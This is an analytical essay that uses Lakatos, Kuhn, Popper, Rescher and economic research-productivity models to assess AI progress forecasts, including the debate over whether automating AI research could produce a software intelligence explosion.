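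Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, imagines a planet that strays slightly from the orbit Newton's theory predicts. A Newtonian keeps the theory and suggests that an unseen planet is pulling on the first one. If a bigger telescope finds no second planet, perhaps a cloud of dust is hiding it. If a satellite finds no cloud, perhaps its instruments were at fault.

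Supporters of this research programme protect its "hard core", Newton's laws. The assumptions about planets, dust and instruments form a "protective belt" that they may change. Changing the belt is good science if each new version predicts something nobody expected and at least some of these predictions come true. Lakatos called such a programme progressive. One of his main examples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), is the return of Halley's comet, which Edmond Halley predicted from Newton's theory decades in advance. In a degenerating programme, supporters only explain failures after they happen, or make new predictions that turn out false.

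A forecaster who follows Lakatos would extrapolate a trend while the research programme behind it keeps producing successful predictions. They would treat a growing share of effort spent explaining failures as a warning sign that the trend may break.

### Dreyfus and the first step

Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher and a critic of AI since the 1960s, applied this test to symbolic AI in the 1992 edition of his book, *What Computers Still Can't Do*. The hard core of symbolic AI was the idea that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules. Early programs impressed many people by proving theorems in logic and solving algebra word problems, but they then failed at everyday common sense.

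Researchers kept the core assumptions and changed the protective belt around them. They confined programs to toy worlds of blocks, then gave them descriptions of typical situations such as a birthday party. In 1984 a project called Cyc set out to enter millions of everyday facts by hand. Dreyfus thought more facts would not help, because a program would need still more facts to know which ones mattered in a given situation. He judged the research programme to be degenerating.

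He also accused AI researchers of the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that an early success is the first step on a continuous path to human-level intelligence. He credited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with identifying the fallacy. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward the moon. A monkey that kept climbing ten meters a minute would arrive in about 73 years, but the tree may be only 30 meters tall. The formula for years to a milestone would still give a date, because it doesn't include a ceiling.

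Dreyfus was right about symbolic AI, which most researchers later abandoned as the main route to general intelligence, but he judged particular tasks less reliably. In 1965 he scorned the chess programs of the day, and two years later a chess program beat him. He also doubted that neural networks would generalize as people do unless they had humanlike bodies and needs. Language models have neither, yet they handle conversation and a good deal of common sense. His criticism was stronger when he explained why a particular method kept failing than when he concluded that something was beyond computers in general.

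### Is deep learning a progressive programme?

The hard core of deep learning, as its supporters have treated it since GPT-3, is the claim that large neural networks become more capable when developers train them with more computing power and data. The protective belt includes assumptions about which data to use, how to train the networks, and how long a model should work on each answer. The table uses Lakatos's test to classify some recent episodes in deep learning.

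| Episode | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI fitted a curve to the errors of small models | GPT-3's error stayed on the curve | Successful prediction |
| In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected that a little reinforcement learning would let models reason for longer | OpenAI released a reasoning model within months | Successful prediction |
| In March 2025 Todd expected four sources of progress to last through 2028 | All four were still working in late 2026 | Successful so far |
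| Several training runs much larger than GPT-4's brought no very large jump | Developers relied more on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning | Patch that led to new successes |
| Models don't retain what they learn in use | Chatbots save notes from earlier conversations | Patch, and the weakness remains |
| Models make mistakes about simple pictures | Longer reasoning helps little | Unsolved anomaly |

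Overall, deep learning looks like a progressive programme with some persistent anomalies. Dreyfus complained that symbolic AI's successes stayed in narrow domains, whereas developers have extended deep learning from images and speech to conversation, programming and mathematics. However, the successful predictions have been more about inputs, error and general direction than about particular abilities.

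Such a record can be used to estimate how likely a programme is to stall. Suppose that supporters of a progressive programme get 70 percent of their predictions right and supporters of a degenerating one get 30 percent. Someone who is 50 percent confident that a programme is progressive should become 93 percent confident after four of five predictions succeed. If a progressive programme has a 3 percent chance of stalling each year and a degenerating one has a 15 percent chance, their estimate of the chance of a stall within ten years should fall from 53 to 30 percent. This calculation requires a list of predictions drawn up in advance, and the table above was not compiled that way.

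### The breaks of 2010 and 2024

In his Astral Codex Ten review of Cotra's forecast, Alexander counts only two breaks in trend in the history of AI. The size of training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and time horizons began to grow faster around 2024.

A forecast based on chip prices alone would have missed the first break. Someone in 2010 who expected training compute to double every two years, as Moore's law suggests, would have predicted a 32-fold increase by 2020. At 5× a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for language models since 2020, compute would have grown about 10 million-fold over the same decade. The break came as researchers were adopting graphics chips and neural networks, a change of method that also altered the trend in spending by giving companies a reason to spend more.

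Kuhn's theory doesn't fit this episode neatly. Before 2012, half a dozen methods coexisted, with no obvious crisis in any of them. That resembles what Kuhn called the pre-paradigm period, in which rival schools compete until one succeeds so impressively that the others' followers join it. On this reading, AlexNet's victory gave AI its first paradigm, which has not yet been replaced, so the estimate of two paradigm changes in 70 years has no basis.

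The second break coincided with models that reason at run time, producing a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. METR's doubling time for horizons has roughly halved since then. Alexander doesn't think run-time reasoning was the kind of paradigm-breaking insight that Yudkowsky had predicted. By Lakatos's test he is right, since reasoning models are still large neural networks, and developers changed only the protective belt by adding a second way to use computing power. He is less clearly right if "paradigm" has Kuhn's narrower meaning of an achievement that others imitate. Reasoning models gave developers a new kind of problem to work on, in which a computer checks the final answer and training rewards whatever steps led to a correct one.

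For a forecaster, whether a change counts as a new paradigm matters less than how it affects the trend. An extension of the existing approach halved the doubling time, so a break in trend must be more likely than a paradigm change. Pretraining may have had another break in February 2026, when OpenAI's perplexity scores began to improve much faster.

All of these breaks sped up progress. This is only a weak reason to expect the next one to do the same, because Alexander's count leaves out the AI winters.

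### Only in hindsight?

The most serious objection to using Kuhn or Lakatos in forecasting is that their categories are hard to apply until the episode they describe is over. Lakatos admitted that scientists often recognize a decisive experiment only decades later. In 1802 Thomas Young said his double-slit experiment had decided between two theories of light, but others accepted this only after Augustin Fresnel developed the wave theory much further.

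In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, argued that the research programme explaining IQ differences between groups by environment was degenerating compared with the one explaining them by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn showed that IQ scores had risen enormously between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts how this suddenly put the environmental programme ahead.

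A programme can also recover because of progress in another field. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. But chemists measured chlorine's weight as 35.5, however carefully they purified it, and by 1860 one leading chemist had concluded that the idea was baseless. In the early twentieth century, Ernest Rutherford's school of physicists found that an element can be a mixture of atoms with different weights, which chemical methods can't separate. Graphics chips, developed outside the field, similarly helped neural networks recover. A forecaster in 1975 or 2005 could have correctly judged that neural networks were stagnating and still been wrong to dismiss them.

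Paul Feyerabend argued that such recoveries undermine Lakatos's test. If scientists must abandon degenerating programmes, they will abandon some that would have recovered, and if they may continue, the test doesn't tell them what to do. Lakatos replied that his test was for appraising programmes, not for telling scientists which ones to pursue. That didn't satisfy Feyerabend, but forecasters can still use the test because they don't have to decide whether to close a laboratory. They can give a degenerating programme a lower chance of success, such as 10 percent instead of 50.

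Benchmarks make hindsight less of a problem in AI. The number of deep learning papers began to rise rapidly in 2013, a year after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Kuhn similarly suggested that a shift in which works researchers cite might reveal a revolution. The rise in papers would still have been a late signal for a forecaster, since the growth of training runs had changed around 2010.

Kuhn and Lakatos also wrote mainly about theories, and Kuhn noted that he had said almost nothing about technology. A physicist who adopts Einstein's theory has to give up some of Newton's assumptions, but an engineer can use a neural network and a hand-written program in the same product. AI companies do this when they let a language model run a calculator or a chess engine. Engineers can therefore replace an old method partially and gradually, which can make the break in a trend smaller than the comparison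 with scientific revolutions would suggest.

### Popper's argument against prophecy

Karl Popper doubted that anyone could forecast history at all. He argued against what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws that let us foresee its course, and his main example was Marxism. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) sets out Popper's argument in five steps, summarized below.

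1. The growth of knowledge has a strong influence on human history.
2. Scientific methods can't predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the course of human history.
4. It follows that there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicism needs such a theory, so it fails.

Thomas Malthus predicted mass starvation from population growth and the limits of farming. He couldn't know what people would later learn about producing food.

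Popper's argument depends mostly on its second step, which he defends by saying that if we could predict tomorrow's discovery in full, we would already have made it today. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever we don't know yet, then we don't know it, but this doesn't show how much of it there will be or how much it will matter. People can also foresee a discovery in outline, as some did when they predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build one. *Predictability and the growth of knowledge* (Lagerspetz, 2004) defends Popper against some of his critics but finds that his argument itself rests on a weak form of historicism.

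Popper's argument rules out forecasting the content of a discovery, but not necessarily the rate of discovery. Suppose researchers try 1,000 independent ideas a year, each with a 1 percent chance of working, and each success cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.26. They will average ten successes a year, which together cut the compute needed about tenfold. Over a decade they will probably have between 80 and 120 successes, for an average reduction of between 6× and 16× a year. We can forecast this without knowing which ideas will work. But if progress depends on one great idea with a 5 percent chance of arriving each year, there are no repeated successes to average over. Popper's objection is therefore much stronger against McCarthy's model, in which AI depends on breakthroughs by Einsteins, than against a model with many small improvements.

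Popper's distinction between laws and trends is more useful to forecasters. A law holds everywhere, while a trend depends on conditions and can reverse when they change. Scaling laws are trends in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that scientific predictions usually have the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Astronomers can give a date for an eclipse only because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, so they know the conditions will hold. AI progress depends on budgets, chip factories and governments, none of which is isolated or repetitive.

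A forecaster can state the conditions a forecast depends on and give each a probability. Suppose the milestone arrives in six years if training compute keeps growing 5× a year and algorithmic progress continues at 2×. If the first condition has a 60 percent chance of holding and the second has an 80 percent chance given the first, the six-year forecast has a 48 percent chance of applying. Readers who know more about chip factories can change the 60 percent without discarding the rest.

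Publishing a forecast can also change the conditions. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx and make reforms to prevent the revolution he predicted. Moore's law, by contrast, helped make itself true. Warnings about AI could have either effect, since they might lead governments to restrict it or persuade investors that it is worth buying.

### Problems solved and abilities gained

In *Progress and Its Problems*, the philosopher Larry Laudan proposed measuring a research tradition's progress by the problems it had solved, weighted by importance, minus the anomalies and conceptual difficulties it had created. He distinguished this total from its rate of growth, and held that scientists may reasonably accept the tradition with the highest total while working on the one that is improving fastest.

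That distinction helps forecasters spot a replacement early. Suppose an established approach has solved 100 problems and solves two more each year, while a new one has solved 10 and solves 12 more each year. The new approach looks much worse today but catches up in nine years. A forecaster who compared only current performance would miss the coming replacement for most of that time.

Problems are hard to count, because labeling photographs could be one problem or a thousand, one for each kind of object. Stuart and Winters also note in *Learning Curves in Orbit* that, on this kind of account, a field makes progress when it decides that an unsolved problem doesn't matter. Block came close to this when he defended the perceptron by arguing that its failures hardly mattered. He may have been right, but his argument did not make the machine more capable.

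Stuart and Winters propose that scientific progress is an improvement in scientists' abilities. They base this on interviews with 25 people in space research, who cared mainly about whether AI helped them solve particular problems and do useful things they couldn't do before. Twenty of the 25 worked for one large organization, and what scientists value may differ from what progress is. Still, the definition suits engineering better than one that requires truth or understanding, and it is close to what AI forecasters mean by capability.

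It also makes comparisons across paradigms easier. Newton's and Einstein's followers may disagree about what "mass" means, but anyone can check whether a symbolic program or a neural network transcribes more words correctly. A forecaster can therefore plot one ability through several changes of method, as Moravec did with the price of computing from mechanical calculators to microchips. Such a plot can't show whether the next method will arrive on time. If nobody measured an ability under the old paradigm, forecasters will also have no earlier points to extrapolate from.

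## Rescher, Price and the rising cost of discovery

The rate of discovery is easiest to forecast when researchers try many small ideas and each has about the same chance of working. Several writers on science have argued that this chance falls over time, because researchers find the easy ideas first.

### Growth that has to stop

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price counted journals, papers and scientists back to the seventeenth century and found that they had doubled every 10 to 15 years. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and a career lasts 45 years, seven-eighths of all scientists who have ever worked are working now. That was also true in 1800, so every generation of scientists has felt it lived in an age of unusually fast growth.

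Price argued that this growth had to stop. Another hundredfold increase, which would take about a century, would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog". He expected an S-curve, with growth slowing as talented people and money ran short.

Price was right about the arithmetic, but science has been slow to reach his ceiling. The number of published papers still doubles about every 12 years, partly because countries that did little research in 1963 now do a lot. His ceiling also depends on the size of the human population, whereas AIs doing research would be limited by chips and electricity.

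### Rescher's logarithm

Price mostly counted how much science people did. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher asked how much of it was important. In *Scientific Progress* (1978), he proposed that the total number of first-rate findings grows with the logarithm of all the effort that has gone into science:

**first-rate findings = K × log10(total effort)**

Each tenfold increase in total effort therefore adds the same number of first-rate findings, K. Less important findings are easier to produce. If total effort rises a hundredfold, routine findings rise a hundredfold and merely important ones, which grow with the square root of effort, rise tenfold. First-rate findings increase by only 2K.

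Rescher explained this by comparing science to an arms race against nature. Once researchers have learned what they can from one generation of instruments, they need more powerful and more expensive ones to see anything new. He expected discoveries to keep getting more expensive, but he didn't think science would run out of them.

Under Rescher's law, first-rate findings would come much more slowly once science reached Price's ceiling. While yearly effort doubles every 15 years, total effort grows tenfold every 50 years, so science gains K first-rate findings in each half-century. If yearly effort then stays fixed, the next K findings take about 195 years, and the K after that take about 1,950.

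The weak point is the standard for calling a discovery first-rate. People may remember a roughly fixed number of discoveries as great, in which case the count would grow slowly however fast science advanced.

### Chips, crops and medicine

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb avoided that problem in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020) by using measured output. They divided the yearly percentage improvement in a technology by the number of researchers working on it, estimated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers.

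| Field | Measure of progress | Change in progress per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Density of components | Falls about 7% a year |
| Crops | Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | Falls about 5% a year |
| Medicine | Years of life saved from cancer and heart disease | Falls at a similar rate to crops |
| Whole US economy | Productivity growth | Falls more than 5% a year, or 41-fold since the 1930s |

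Doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, and Moore's law continued because the industry kept hiring more of them.

These results depend on measuring progress in percentages. A doubling in 2014 added far more components to a chip than one in 1971, so productivity measured as components added per researcher rose sharply. Percentages suit AI forecasts better, because progress in the simple model is also measured in multiples of effective compute.

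### The research equation

Economists and AI forecasters often describe research with an equation that Jones introduced in 1995:

**dA/dt = θ × L^λ × A^(1−β)**

Here A is the efficiency of current methods, such as how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing, and dA/dt is how fast that efficiency improves. L is research input, and the constant θ sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.7, doubling their number makes progress only 1.6 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, once a team has made its methods four times as efficient, it improves them at half the earlier percentage rate.

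Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

**growth rate = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)**

For this rate to stay constant, L^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β. If research input grows at rate n and efficiency grows at rate g, that means λn = βg, so

**g = λn / β**

If the ratio λ/β is 1.5 and research input doubles every year, efficiency doubles 1.5 times a year, so it grows 2.8× a year. If input stops growing, progress slows toward zero but never stops completely.

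This is close to Rescher's law. When λ is 1, the equation implies that each tenfold increase in total effort eventually multiplies efficiency by the same factor. If every tenfold gain in efficiency counts as one first-rate finding, findings grow with the logarithm of effort. Rescher's steady rate of great discoveries and an AI company's exponential gains in efficiency can therefore come from the same process, measured in different units.

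In the equation, "ideas are getting harder to find" means only that β is above zero. Chip density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled about 4.2 times, so λ/β for chips was around 5. Progress per researcher therefore fell quickly in the same industry where extra research produced the most progress.

### When AI does the research

So far, L has grown because companies hired people and bought equipment. Suppose instead that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. A gain in efficiency then lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Substituting this into the equation gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). As A increases, this rate rises if λ/β is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

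Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next two doublings need 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If the next two need only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling. The equation then predicts infinite progress after eight months, though in reality some physical limit would prevent this.

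The next table applies the equation to the case where the first doubling takes a month.

| λ/β | Second doubling | Time for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61 days | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 41 days | 4.5 years |
| 0.83 | 35 days | 21 months |
| 1 | 30 days | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 24 days | 4.4 months |
| 3 | 19 days | 2.7 months |

Little changes suddenly when the ratio crosses 1, although that threshold gets most of the attention. A ratio of 0.83 counts as a fizzle but still produces a thousandfold gain in under two years. The difference between 0.5 and 0.83 matters far more to a forecaster than the difference between 0.83 and 1.

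### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers estimate λ/β by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* has its best data for Stockfish, a chess program whose developers measure the gain from every change and record how many tests they run. For most other kinds of software, Epoch AI had only one average growth rate and a count of people publishing papers. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates with others that Forethought reports.

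| Field | λ/β |
|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 0.32, or 0.25 when Epoch AI repeated the calculation |
| Chess software | 0.83 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimization) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4, very roughly |
| AI chips, 2006–2022 | About 5, possibly too high |

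The chess estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so a value above 1 is possible. The figures for image recognition and reinforcement learning measure training efficiency, but the feedback loop depends on how efficiently a system can be run.

Forethought's best guess for AI software is 1 to 4, after allowing for gains that the efficiency data don't measure, such as better prompting and new abilities. Forethought lowers the range to 0.5 to 2 if the stock of chips stays fixed.

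The ratio also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. If research input grows 5× a year, as fast as training compute, then algorithmic progress of 3× a year gives a ratio of 0.7, and 10× gives 1.4. Patel and Han also found that better data contributed more than better models. Companies can buy data, so some of what looks like a return on research may be a return on spending.

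### Experiments need chips

The strongest reason to doubt a runaway loop is that AI researchers learn mostly from experiments, which require chips. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips could think of far more ideas than they could test.

One way to include this is to make research effort depend on both inputs:

**effort = chips^(2/3) × labor^(1/3)**

If the number of chips is fixed, doubling the labor raises effort by only 26 percent. Progress then accelerates only if λ/β is above 3 instead of 1. The post *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* applies this formula to growth rates meant to represent an AI laboratory. These rates imply a ratio just below 1 when chips and labor grow together, and about a third of that when only labor grows.

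The two-thirds figure is uncertain, and researchers can use fewer chips in several ways. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. But if chips and labor can't replace each other beyond some point, effort has a ceiling and the loop stops there, whatever the ratio.

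Another version of the objection concerns methods that work well only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match the newer model, so its methods seem to have become 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale, however, the new methods are only 2.5 times as efficient as the old ones.

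Davidson thinks this effect is small if companies measure progress every few months, as he guesses they do. In his example, though, it lowers the estimated ratio by about a quarter, enough to turn 1.2 into 0.9. He asks AI companies to publish the comparison at a fixed scale. The earlier post suggests giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets, which would be a more direct test.

### Davidson's models

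Davidson has worked on this feedback loop since at least 2023, when he published a model for Open Philanthropy in which chips, spending and software respond to automation. The model mainly estimated the time between AI that could do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. His median estimate was about three years.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a network of industries that improve one another. Better software helps engineers design chips, for example, and better chips help software developers. Growth explodes if these loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simulation based on recent trends, complete automation of software research and only 5 percent automation elsewhere produced a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks didn't prevent this in the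 simulation as long as AI took over tasks quickly enough.

The extra loops make the result depend less on the software ratio. They also reintroduce the years needed to build factories and power plants.

### Chollet and the paradox

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC reasoning tests, thinks we can already test the idea of runaway feedback against the history of science. In AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he argues that science improves itself, since computers and the internet help scientists do better science. Yet he says its progress is roughly linear, even though the people and money it uses grow exponentially.

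His evidence includes a survey by Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about science, and Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe. They asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries. The scientists rated work from the 1980s about as highly as work from the 1910s, even though the number of researchers had grown enormously.

Chollet offers several reasons. Improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. A newcomer to quantum mechanics has to learn far more than its founders did. Researchers have already run the cheap experiments. As a field grows, its members find it harder to keep up with each other's work.

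The argument is good evidence for Rescher's law, but weaker evidence against fast AI progress. If significance grows with the logarithm of efficiency, a field can produce equally significant advances every year, each of which cuts the cost of AI tenfold. The feedback in science has also been very incomplete, because people take decades to raise and train, so better science didn't produce proportionally more scientists. AI systems that could do all of a researcher's work would remove that delay.

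Narayanan and Kapoor call a similar pattern the "production-progress paradox". Scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, but by the available measures progress stayed constant or slowed. In 1970, about 90 percent of Nobel Prizes rewarded work from the previous 20 years, compared with 50 percent in 2015.

They doubt that a shortage of easy ideas explains most of this, since new fields such as genetics and computer science keep supplying them. They put more weight on institutions. Universities reward scientists for publishing many papers, and readers with limited time rely on work that is already famous. If they are right, AI would make matters worse by producing more papers, like adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

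In the research equation, a shortage of easy ideas means a high β, and crowding means a low λ. Both lower the ratio. AI companies can't avoid a high β, but they may avoid much of the crowding that slows universities, since they can test a method directly instead of counting papers.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

Cotra and Denain found a seven-fold speedup since February 2026 in the perplexity scores Pachocki published. This looks like direct evidence against diminishing returns. Every model was scored on the same text, which came from OpenAI's own code.

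The change is seven-fold partly because progress was so slow in the earlier period. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they came out almost three years apart. The pseudonymous commenter gw's explanation, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of ordinary research and a large amount of unused computing power took effect at nearly the same time.

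A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose log perplexity starts at 1 and follows the curve that OpenAI fitted before GPT-3, although that curve was for different text. Effective compute must then grow 1.6× a year for log perplexity to fall by 0.022 a year, and 34× a year for it to fall by 0.156. If the gains since February also reflect work from the two years before, the fall averages 0.059 a year, which requires growth of a little under 4× a year, an unremarkable rate for AI.

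The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph may be an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the scores are adjusted for this.

Loss also tracks overall capability poorly. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). In 2026, loss broke from its trend while two broad capability indexes did not, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain this, METR researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how much they gain from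 writing longer answers.

### Has the loop started?

A feedback loop should produce one speedup after another. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger argues that each leading company has had only one. OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch AI's capability index roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI, could have caused both speedups. In the equation, that would be a one-time rise in θ, which provides little evidence about λ/β.

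Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that reinforcement learning caused some of the speedup, but still thinks a runaway loop has become somewhat more likely. He divides the loop into three steps: better AI does more research work, the extra work adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Recent evidence has strengthened his belief in the first step the most. On the second, he notes that AI labor has already made research about twice as fast without a chip shortage stopping it. That counts against the strictest theories of bottlenecks, but chips could still become a limit later.

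Davidson considers the question open. Even if progress never accelerates by itself, he expects automation to make it two to three times as fast. In the simple model, a millionfold gap that takes six years to close at tenfold yearly growth would then take two to three years.

### Old problems in mathematics

AI's results in mathematics seem to contradict Rescher more directly. Mathematicians had worked on some of these problems for generations, and in 2026 a language model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. If great discoveries keep getting more expensive, their cost shouldn't suddenly fall so far.

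But 88 hours is only the elapsed time. If 10,000 copies of a model had worked for that long at a mathematician's pace, they would have put in about 440 working years. Rescher's law predicts a burst of first-rate results whenever total effort rises steeply. Suppose people have put 3 million working years into mathematics. A million AI agents that match human mathematicians and work around the clock would add about 4.4 million a year, so they would raise the total tenfold in about six years. At the pace Price measured, a tenfold rise took 50 years. Under Rescher's law, mathematics would therefore produce as many first-rate results in those six years as it used to produce in 50.

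AI may also have changed which problems are easy. The problems that people left unsolved were hard for people, but some of them may suit a system that can draw on every branch of mathematics and work without tiring. For example, the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances used tools from a distant field. Such an advantage would again raise θ once, and progress would slow after AI had solved the problems that suited it best.

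Growing inputs and a one-time jump can therefore explain the results of 2026 even if returns are still diminishing. Forecasters could test this by recording how much computing each new proof takes. If comparably famous problems take more and more computing to solve through 2027 with the same models, ideas are getting harder for AI to find too. The answer would apply only partly to AI research, because a new training method, unlike a proof, has to be tested in experiments on chips.
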